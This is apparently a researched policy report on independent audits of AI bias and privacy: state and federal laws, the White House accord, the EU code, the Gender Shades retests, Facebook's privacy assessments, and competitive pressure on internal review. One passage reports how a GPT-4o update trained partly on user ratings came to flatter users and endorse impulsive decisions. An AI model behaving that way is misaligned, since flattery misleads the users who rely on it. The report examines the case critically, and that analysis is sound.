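The accord names risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems without anyone intending it. A break-in can expose personal data, so the auditor may examine some privacy failures, but the accord doesn't mention bias or how companies use customers' conversations.

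It also creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to have minimum standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The hiring deadline is also a month before the standards are due. An auditor that starts before the company has written its standards may help write them, and would then be assessing its own advice.

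Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different reviews. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods, independent checks on the auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation.

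Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so these recommendations would bring it business and could exclude competitors such as universities and small non-profits. The criticism is still correct, because the accord asks for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" and leaves each company to decide who meets that description. But Desai's proposals don't address the problem the Gujarat researchers studied, because an accredited firm still has a reason to please the developer that chooses and pays it.

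### Proposals in Congress

Federal law could eventually replace some of these arrangements. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, groups independent verification with transparency and whistleblower protection under "frontier" AI governance, meaning rules for the most advanced models.

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, but it had not advanced by September. MLex (2026) reports that the bill would require third-party audits of frontier model developers and override state laws that impose new duties on the same subjects. Because the bill concerns risks from frontier models, it seems unlikely to override New York's audits of hiring tools, but it could prevent states from strengthening Illinois's approach.

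OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and both California laws, but they want Congress to set a national standard. They have a practical reason, since a developer would rather give one qualified auditor access to its secrets than satisfy several states with different rules. A national law limited to catastrophic risk would still leave bias and most privacy questions to other laws.

### The European code of practice

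The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories must normally have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for what the act calls systemic risks. A signatory can skip these tests if it shows that the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early enough and still couldn't find a qualified evaluator. After release, it should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model and publish the criteria for choosing them.

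The European code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. California's verification law has a similar definition but omits financial dependence and allows payment at market rates. The European definition is stricter, but it doesn't specify how much payment makes an evaluator financially dependent, and the developer still chooses the evaluator.

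Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider whether its model poses other systemic risks, and the code lists discrimination and privacy as possibilities. If the developer decides that neither is a systemic risk for its model, no external evaluator has to test for either. The European Commission's AI Office can challenge that decision and has been able to enforce the act's duties on these developers since August 2026.

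| Rule or promise | Must a developer use an outside reviewer? | What independence requires | Are bias and privacy in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | No | No impairing interests and no auditing of one's own work | Privacy controls probably, tests of a model for bias probably not |
| California SB 813 | No | No operational or management dependence, and no fee tied to the result | Possibly, depending on the agency's criteria |
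| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Audit by an independent third party | The focus is on catastrophic risk |
| Virginia HB 797 | No | Left to future legislation | Undecided |
| White House accord | Promised, but not legally required | No definition | Neither is named |
| EU code of practice | Usually, if it has signed | No financial, operational or management dependence | Only if the developer identifies them as systemic risks |

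### Are there good enough standards for auditors?

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, argues that California acted too soon. MLex quotes a BSA representative as saying that national and international standards are still developing, and that California should build on them instead of creating a separate system that "adds fragmentation". The BSA's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) shows that the group had opposed the registry since at least the previous year.

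BSA's members have an interest in avoiding new requirements, but audits without agreed methods can be worthless, like the New York audit that relied on random numbers. Too many competing standards would also let a company choose the easiest one.

California's laws partly address this objection. The verification law requires the agency to consider existing standards, align its rules with them where practicable and accept suitable reports that a company prepared for another purpose. The registry law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards where these exist, and nobody has to register until 2029. Waiting for a complete set of standards would also let companies call almost anything an "audit".

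Existing standards for AI include the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The Transparency Coalition calls the US framework the only generally recognised one, which overlooks ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and builds on general rules that prohibit certifiers from selling clients advice about their management systems. These standards help an auditor judge a company's procedures, but not whether its model is biased. Accounting standards have the same limitation. They cover how to stay objective and document evidence, but not how to design a bias test, such as which names to put on a pair of CVs.

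The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, is more worried about what reviewers will examine than about fragmentation. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outside reviewers can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But it notes that tests often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

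The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) argues that for outside assessment to work, policymakers need to make sure that reviewers examine the most important causes of risk and the harms that affect people most, and that the system protects the public more than it protects AI companies. It warns that a badly designed system could fail on any of these points. Its example is New York's hiring law, whose scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour.

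The condition about harms that affect people most is the hardest for the new rules to meet. Discrimination and privacy violations already happen, but Illinois, the White House and the main European requirements concentrate on catastrophes. California still has time to cover these harms. Its agency must set up working groups to advise on the criteria for verification organisations, and the law guarantees places only for AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency may add others, so it could invite discrimination lawyers, privacy specialists and people whom hiring tools have rejected before it settles the criteria.

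## Do outside reviews change the systems they examine?

Even a fully independent reviewer achieves little if the company ignores the findings. Measuring a review's effect requires testing the system before and after the review, preferably alongside similar systems that nobody reviewed. The best-known attempt involved face-analysis software, not language models.

### Face analysis before and after a public audit

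In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying a face in a photograph as male or female. Their study, *Gender Shades* (2018), used a set of photographs of members of parliament that had a more even mix of sexes and skin tones than earlier test sets. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the company behind Face++, in December 2017 and named all three publicly in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates.

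| Product | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 (points) | Gap, 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions by the time of the retest. IBM took 66 days, and the other two took about 190. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. They barely changed for lighter-skinned men, for whom the software had made almost no mistakes.

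There is good reason to think the audit caused much of this improvement. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their updates, and results improved most for the group it had highlighted. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody tested them in 2017 and they may have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. The researchers also chose these companies deliberately, adding Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. The audit may therefore already have influenced Kairos.

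With earlier results for the unnamed companies, the researchers could have estimated the effect of the audit like this:

Effect = fall in the named companies' gap − fall in the unnamed companies' gap

If the gap had fallen by 20 points for the named companies and by 5 points for the others, the estimated effect would be 15 points. This estimate still would not separate the effect of publicity from the effects of the private warning or competition between the named companies.

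The retest also provided a check on the companies' own claims. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the outside researchers found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence.

The improvement may have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task researchers had publicly audited them on. Both companies had updated their software after the audit results came out. Amazon was named only in the second audit, which strengthens the case that public audits work. But the results also suggest that companies mainly fix what they expect outsiders to test. In 2019, a US government study of 189 face recognition programs found that many were far more likely to mistake one person for another if the people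 were Black or Asian.

Fixing the bias also created a privacy problem. To make its training data more diverse, IBM built a dataset from photographs that people had posted on Flickr without knowing that anyone would use them for face recognition.

### The Facebook assessments that found no problem

The outside assessors of Facebook's privacy programme had far better access than the *Gender Shades* researchers but missed a much larger problem. In 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of letting outside apps take more data than it had told users. Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law, and the resulting 2012 order required an outside assessment of the programme every two years for 20 years.

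Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Facebook told the FTC in 2013 that the first assessment had involved fifteen weeks of work at its headquarters and more than 65 meetings.

Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, created a quiz app that about 270,000 people used. The app also collected data about their Facebook friends, and Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The transfer may have affected as many as 87 million people. According to EPIC, a privacy group that sued the FTC to obtain PwC's assessments of Facebook, the 2013–15 report covers the period when Kogan developed the app, and the 2015–17 report covers the period when Facebook discovered the transfer. Both reports concluded that Facebook's controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy.

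PwC interviewed employees and observed how controls worked. In a 2015 letter that became public in 2018, Facebook said its privacy programme consisted of nine "assertions", written by its own management and supported by 61 controls. PwC's 2017 opinion, reproduced in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), was "based upon" the programme as management had described it.

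In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018) argues that privacy reviews under these orders rarely find problems that the company has overlooked. Gray quotes a security expert who compares them to certifying that an athlete has cleared a high-jump bar that the athlete designed. Another expert says that a weak assessment checks that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a proper audit tries to set a weak password.

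The same weakness applied to Facebook's apps. One of its controls required developers to agree to its rules, and PwC could confirm that this control existed even though Kogan broke the rules by passing on the data. To catch him, a reviewer would have had to examine what his app collected and where the data went. The Department of Justice also alleged in its 2019 complaint that Facebook had let some developers keep collecting data about users' friends as late as June 2018, despite privacy settings that appeared to prevent it.

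The company also had considerable control over how assessors judged it. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that companies under such orders could choose the standard and change it between assessments, as Facebook did. Assessors often accepted written policies as sufficient evidence.

The FTC asked twice whether PwC had examined the effect of companies Facebook had bought. PwC replied in 2015 that it had left out affiliates that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. Its letter called Facebook "our client". EPIC says the FTC accepted the answers without further inquiry.

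The Los Angeles Times article *Audit of Facebook's privacy practices found no problems* (2018) notes that more than half of PwC's 54-page 2017 report was fully redacted in the public version. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Facebook never told PwC about Cambridge Analytica or PwC knew and considered it irrelevant.

### What the 2019 order changed

In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a new order. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019):

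- Facebook still selects the assessor, but a committee of independent directors and the FTC must approve the choice and any removal.
- The assessor may not rely primarily on management's assertions, and must identify the evidence for each finding and explain why it is sufficient.
- The assessor must identify any gaps or weaknesses in the privacy programme.
- Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor.
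- If Facebook confirms that an outside party has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days.
- The assessor meets the directors' committee every quarter, partly without management in the room.

The reporting rule would have required Facebook to tell the FTC and its assessor about Cambridge Analytica within a month of confirming what had happened.

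A different firm, Protiviti, carried out the first assessment under the new order and was much more critical. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that Protiviti found "gaps and weaknesses" in July 2021. The 230-page report called some of the shortfalls "substantial", according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Facebook's chief privacy officer, Protti (2021), said that the agreement with the FTC had already improved almost every part of the company's privacy work. Both could be true, but Facebook and the FTC redacted the details outsiders would need to judge. MLex reports that one criticism left unredacted was that Facebook had yet to "fully establish and mature" independent privacy standards and oversight.

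The new rules probably helped make the report more critical, but other things had changed too. There was a new assessor, Facebook had rebuilt its privacy programme, and everyone involved knew that the earlier reports had missed a scandal.

In 2023, the FTC cited Protiviti's findings when it alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, had not fully complied with the order. The agency proposed further restrictions, including a ban on making money from children's data. Meta called the action baseless and said it had spent vast resources on its privacy programme. In January 2024, a judge refused to stop the FTC from pursuing the changes while Meta appealed, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc*.

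Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, opposed the settlement and argued that the violations resulted directly from Facebook's advertising business. An assessor can report gaps in the privacy programme, but has no authority to make the company depend less on personal data.

### Why some audits lead to change

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, as well as work by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultants. Only some of this work led to change. Among academic audits, the most visible changes tended to follow those that publicly named a target and attracted attention from the press, activists or regulators. Academic authors seldom demanded specific changes.

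Some of the clearest results came from work done outside universities. Foxglove, a non-profit legal group, helped force the British authorities to abandon an algorithm for A-level grades and another for sorting visa applications. Microsoft withdrew a dataset of celebrities' faces after a Financial Times investigation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter acknowledged a problem with its photo-cropping tool and stopped using it for most previews.

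This doesn't prove that private reviews fail. Birhane and colleagues looked for documented effects in audit reports and the news, where the results of public audits are much more likely to appear. If a company quietly corrects a fault after a confidential review, researchers may never hear about it. The public knows about the gap that testers found in DALL-E's safeguards, for example, only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that confidentiality agreements can let a company decide which findings to share.

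Publishing a review's findings also has little effect unless someone who sees them can act. Diakopoulos, citing Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) among others, argues that an audit only supplies information, which other people must then understand and use. Those people don't need legal power. *Gender Shades* could not force IBM to do anything, but IBM's customers could go to a competitor. The FTC had legal power over Facebook throughout the years of PwC's assessments, but the assessments gave it little reason to use that power. New York's hiring audits are public, but the law requires no response to a bad result.

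The evidence that retests cause change is weaker. Their clearest benefit is showing whether a company's fix worked, as with IBM, although the prospect of another public test may also encourage a company to make a better fix.

### Has anyone retested language models after an audit?

Published follow-up of this kind is rare for language models. Birhane and colleagues mention a law firm's audit of RoBERTa, an open language model, but the audit's effect on practice was not evident. None of the language model audits described so far was followed by a retest like the one in August 2018, when outsiders repeated the same test on named companies' updated products.

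Later studies sometimes offer partial evidence of whether a review changed a system. The newest models show smaller gaps between names in hiring tests than some older ones did, but researchers used different résumés and instructions, and none traced the improvement to a particular audit. After Hofmann and colleagues found dialect bias in GPT-4 in 2024, another team found it in GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI released that model the same year, so the company had little time to respond to the first finding.

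The best-documented response on privacy came after Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT. OpenAI then changed its privacy notices and the choices it gave users about training on their data. Those changes don't show whether the model memorised less, and a failed attempt to repeat the 2023 extraction attack wouldn't show it either.

Developers retest their own models. Anthropic, for instance, has published political bias scores for successive versions of Claude. These scores are useful, but the company chooses the test and decides what to publish, and IBM's result shows how much those choices can matter.

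Outside reviewers would find it harder to retest a language model than a face analysis system. Small changes in the instructions can alter the results, the developer may withdraw the old version, and published questions can end up in the next model's training data. Buolamwini and Raji avoided the last problem because the companies did not receive the test photographs between the two audits.

For a hiring test, reviewers could publish half of their paired résumés and keep the rest private. They would test several developers' models on both halves, save the answers, and repeat the test on the next versions. If a model improved only on the published half, its developer probably corrected its answers to those résumés without reducing its bias more generally. Reviewers could also delay naming some developers to create a proper comparison group, but those developers' customers would not learn about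 the bias in the meantime.

### Can a passed audit do harm?

Ragnedda and Ruiu call it "bias laundering" when an institution turns a political choice into a technical target and an audit then gives that choice authority. This can happen even if the auditors do not intend to hide anything. For example, an accuracy audit of the American health-care program could have made an unfair policy look sound.

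False assurance can also change people's behaviour. Gray suggests that people may share more information online because they believe the FTC is protecting them. This is plausible, but Gray doesn't measure it. EPIC argues that if the assessments had worked, the FTC would have learned of the problems long before the public learned of Cambridge Analytica.

Defenders of limited audits can reply that such audits still catch faults. *Gender Shades* tested only one task, yet it probably led to a large reduction in errors for darker-skinned women on that task. Waiting until everything could be tested would have left those errors in place.

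Both arguments can be right, depending on what people do after a product passes. Suppose 20 of 100 products have a serious privacy fault and an audit catches six of them. The other 14 pass along with the 80 sound products, so a product that passes still has about a 15% chance of being faulty, compared with 20% before the audit. Suppose also that buyers' own tests catch half of all faults. Without the audit, buyers would find 10 faulty products. If they also test the products that pass, they and the auditor find 13 between them. If they trust the audit and stop testing, the total falls to six, which is four fewer than without the audit.

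An auditor can reduce this danger by stating prominently what the audit did not test. PwC's 2017 opinion would have been less misleading if the public version had shown whether anyone checked what apps did with users' data.

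## What does competitive pressure do to review inside AI companies?

A company's own reviewers can find a fault before it reaches users, but their work takes time, and a rival may launch first. A simple model from game theory shows why two companies might both skip review even though both would be better off doing it.

### Why skipping can pay

Suppose two companies are about to release competing chatbots, and each must decide whether to review its own for bias and privacy faults first. If both review, each gains $3 million. If only one skips the review, it launches early and gains $4 million, while the other gains $1 million. If both skip, neither has a head start, both sell a worse product, and each gains $2 million.

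| | B reviews | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A gains 1, B gains 4 |
| A skips | A gains 4, B gains 1 | A gains 2, B gains 2 |

If company B reviews, company A gains 4 by skipping and 3 by reviewing. If B skips, A gains 2 by skipping and 1 by reviewing. Skipping is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore skip and gain 2 each, though they would have gained 3 each if both had reviewed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

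A sure penalty of 2 for skipping reverses the choice. By skipping, A would now gain 2 if B reviews and 0 if B skips. Reviewing still brings 3 or 1, so it is better in both cases. If the penalty is uncertain, its probability matters as much as its size. Skipping brings an extra 1 whatever the rival does, so on average it stops paying only if:

Probability of a penalty × size of the penalty > 1

A penalty of 2 therefore needs a probability of enforcement above 50%. Real enforcement can fall well short of that, as it did with New York City's hiring law.

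The model leaves out reputation, liability and customers who demand checks, all of which can discourage a company from skipping review. It also treats review as all or nothing and covers only one launch. A company that expects many more launches may keep reviewing for as long as its rival does. The table omits harm to outsiders, such as job applicants rejected by a biased language model. Nobody knows the real payoffs, so the model can explain why a company might neglect review but can't show that any company has.

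### Two departures from Google

Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades*, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020, Gebru and five co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. A draft of the paper warned that racist and sexist language from the web could end up in training data, and that the datasets were becoming too large to check for bias, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

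Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper, and she left the company that December. She and Google disagree about most of the rest. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from each side. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice when the company required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on reducing bias. He also wrote that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone it had consulted about the paper, and that Google had accepted her resignation.

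Gebru says that Google fired her. In her email, she said she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had then sent it to more than 30 researchers. Managers then ordered her to retract it and wouldn't tell her who had objected. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

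Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. In a statement to Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021), the company accused her of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. A source told Axios that Mitchell had been searching company correspondence for evidence supporting Gebru's claims of discrimination. According to NDTV, Dean later apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit.

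These events show that Google could stop its own bias researchers from publishing criticism of a technology it depended on. They are weaker evidence about the effects of competition. Neither email mentions a rival, and ChatGPT came out two years later. Google may simply have been protecting an existing business, which a company without competitors might also do.

### Teams that companies closed or dispersed

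The evidence of competitive pressure is more direct at Microsoft. Its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut the team to about seven in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023. Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting held after the first cut and quoted it in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. In the meeting, John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". He said this pressure was why much of the team had to move elsewhere.

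The team also warned that Bing Image Creator could copy living artists' styles, and suggested blocking prompts containing those artists' names. Employees allege that Microsoft launched the tool without blocking them. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns.

The company also disputes that it was reducing review. Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) explains that the company had moved members of the team into product groups and that the final closure affected seven people. Nearly 350 employees still worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. These figures are good evidence that review at Microsoft continued after the closure, but they don't show how often those employees could delay a product. The recording is also good evidence that the wish to launch quickly determined where the team's members worked.

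Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in its products, in September 2022 while cutting costs, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2022). Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) reports that Meta split up a separate Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of its members to the group that builds generative AI. A Meta spokesperson quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* said the team's members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

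In November 2022, Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine learning ethics team, which had investigated the company's biased photo-cropping tool. The dismissals were part of mass layoffs after Elon Musk bought the company, so new ownership and cost-cutting explain them better than competition with other AI developers does.

Moving reviewers into product teams can make them more effective, because they hear about a product while its design can still change. But it also puts them under managers who have launch deadlines. To show that the move strengthened review, a company could publish how many launches its reviewers delayed or changed before and after it.

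### Meta's automated reviews

For years, Meta's employees reviewed new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook to see whether they could violate users' privacy or cause other harm. In May, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks identified by an AI system and the requirements the team had to meet before launch. According to TipRanks' summary of the report, the plan extended to sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

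Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex issues. Products in the EU would go through a separate process, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP that the report contained "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and that the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

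Both accounts could be partly right. If 90% of Meta's product changes carry little risk, the company could automate those assessments and give its experts more time for the rest. But a risky change may look harmless on the questionnaire. If 100 of 1,000 changes carry a serious risk, and product teams' answers make 10 of them look safe, no expert would see those 10. Human reviewers miss risks too, so a fair comparison would need the error rates of both systems.

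The questionnaire also relies on the people who want to launch a feature to describe its risks. PricewaterhouseCoopers' assessments of Facebook had a similar weakness. Some of these reviews are legally required. *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments* (Ha, 2025) cites NPR as saying that Facebook's 2012 agreement with the FTC requires the company to review its products for privacy risks.

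In the same week, Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that Meta was reorganising its AI teams to release products faster. The timing suggests that Meta automated the reviews because of competition, but it doesn't prove this, because a company with thousands of routine changes to assess would want to automate some of the work anyway.

### The GPT-4o update

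OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a launch that went ahead despite reviewers' doubts. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes that the use of these ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

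Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the new version to a small group of users, and both sets of results looked good. Some of the company's in-house expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. The company had to decide whether a few testers' unease justified holding back an update with otherwise good results. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

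OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. It promised to add a test for flattery and to consider blocking a launch over faults in a model's behaviour, based on testers' judgements even when user trials looked good.

This episode is evidence that popularity with users can outweigh an expert's judgement. It doesn't prove that a race caused the launch, since OpenAI doesn't mention competitors in its account. Relying on popularity should worry anyone who tests for bias, because an average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose an update raises the share of satisfied users from 70% to 72% among most people, but lowers it from 70% to 50% among the 2% who write in a particular dialect. Overall satisfaction still rises, to about 71.6%. A tester who speaks the dialect might notice the problem in an afternoon, but would have only an impression to weigh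 against the satisfaction figures.

### Resignations in 2026

Two employees who resigned from leading developers in 2026 accused the companies of moving too fast. Both were concerned with AI safety broadly, not bias or privacy in particular.

Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left Anthropic in September. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes a post in which Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon is harder to dismiss as merely disgruntled because a senior colleague who stayed agreed. But the post is limited evidence about bias and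 privacy review, because Coxon built models rather than reviewing them and was warning about human extinction.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic in October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next and leaves too little room for care. Robinson also argued that releasing a product and fixing its faults afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

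Robinson knew firsthand how much time OpenAI allowed before a launch. A short schedule would probably leave less time for bias and privacy tests as well, but his public criticism doesn't establish that the company dropped or shortened any of them.

### What ethics staff tell researchers

Interviews can give a better picture of ordinary working life than resignations, which attract attention partly because they are rare. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on one researcher's interviews with 25 people. Most worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning without that focus. The interviewees described three main obstacles.

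Companies put product launches first. Ethics staff could rarely require a change, so they had to persuade product managers, who controlled the time and money. Product teams were usually friendly but often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when a serious change would delay the launch. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make "a better product" instead.

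Companies also rewarded what they could measure, such as revenue and monthly users. One intern had to look for proof that a company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and never saw anyone find any. Engineers who tried fairness software wanted to know what score counted as a pass, but often there was no clear answer.

The third obstacle was frequent reorganisation. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Because ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done, each reorganisation could undo months of work. Those who objected to a launch also risked their careers, and several interviewees thought this risk was greater for people from marginalised groups.

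The sample was small and probably not typical. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk than others, or more afraid to. The researchers also withheld the companies' names, so readers can't check the accounts against the companies' versions.

A much larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), largely supports these findings. It covers 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff reported having too little time to test properly for bias or privacy problems, and leaders often resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch.

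In the same review, many people interviewed before 2023 had never tested a model for fairness, or had done so only after a public incident. Later studies more often found dedicated staff and regular procedures. Companies seem to be doing more internal checking than before, but they still give it too few people and too little time.

Several of the review's authors work at Microsoft, although its conclusions are critical of the industry. A more important limitation is that 106 of the studies relied mainly on interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews can show what staff believe is holding them back, but not how much of it is due to competition. The closest the review comes to a comparison is its finding that start-ups, which often have to grow quickly to survive, struggle more than large companies to make room for this work. But start-ups also have fewer employees, which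 alone could explain the difference.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines competition directly by comparing public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It finds signs at all four of "ethics suppression", in which a company keeps its ethics procedures but they lose their influence over decisions. The study is weak evidence that competition is the cause. One person interpreted all the documents, without interviews or internal records, and chose the companies because they faced strong competition and had already had public disputes. The study doesn't include a similar company under less pressure, so it can't isolate the effect of competition.

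### Can competition improve review?

Competition could also encourage review. If customers prefer a model that someone has checked for bias, a developer that skips the check will lose sales. In the two-company example, suppose buyers pay enough extra for a reviewed product to add 2 to its maker's gain. If its rival reviews, a company then gains 5 by reviewing and 4 by skipping. If its rival doesn't, it gains 3 by reviewing and 2 by skipping. Both companies therefore review.

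Some evidence suggests that competition can encourage review when customers care about the results. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which companies put more effort into explaining their models' decisions once customers asked for it. IBM and Microsoft improved their face analysis software after *Gender Shades* gave customers a way to compare products. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published scores for political bias, which suggests they think some customers or officials care.

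Regulation appears to have a stronger influence. In the Deng review, staff often won support for their work by pointing to legal risk, and European employees commonly said they had learned about responsible AI through the GDPR. Four surveys asked people who work on AI to rank its ethical issues. Privacy came first in all of them, while fairness ranked high in two and lower in the other two. These rankings are consistent with companies taking an issue more seriously when a regulator can punish them for ignoring it, though the surveys can't prove this.

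Legal pressure doesn't guarantee a good review. In finance, human resources and health care, where discrimination law already applied, some studies found that companies made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave anyone the time or training to do it. Interviewees elsewhere warned that arguments based on profit tend to produce superficial checks.

Market pressure is especially unreliable as a check on bias because the buyer is often not the person it harms. An employer pays for a hiring tool, while the applicants it rejects have no say in the purchase. Chatbot users choose the product themselves, and they can compare speed and answer quality within minutes, but they can't easily see whether a chatbot has memorised their data.

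Buyers may also be unable to tell a thorough review from a superficial one. If both kinds of review earn the extra 2, a company that advertises a quick check gains 6 when its rival reviews properly and 4 when its rival also does a quick check. A proper review gains only 5 or 3, respectively. The companies face the original dilemma again, except that both can now claim to have reviewed their products.

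## Which governance structures can protect review from competitive pressure?

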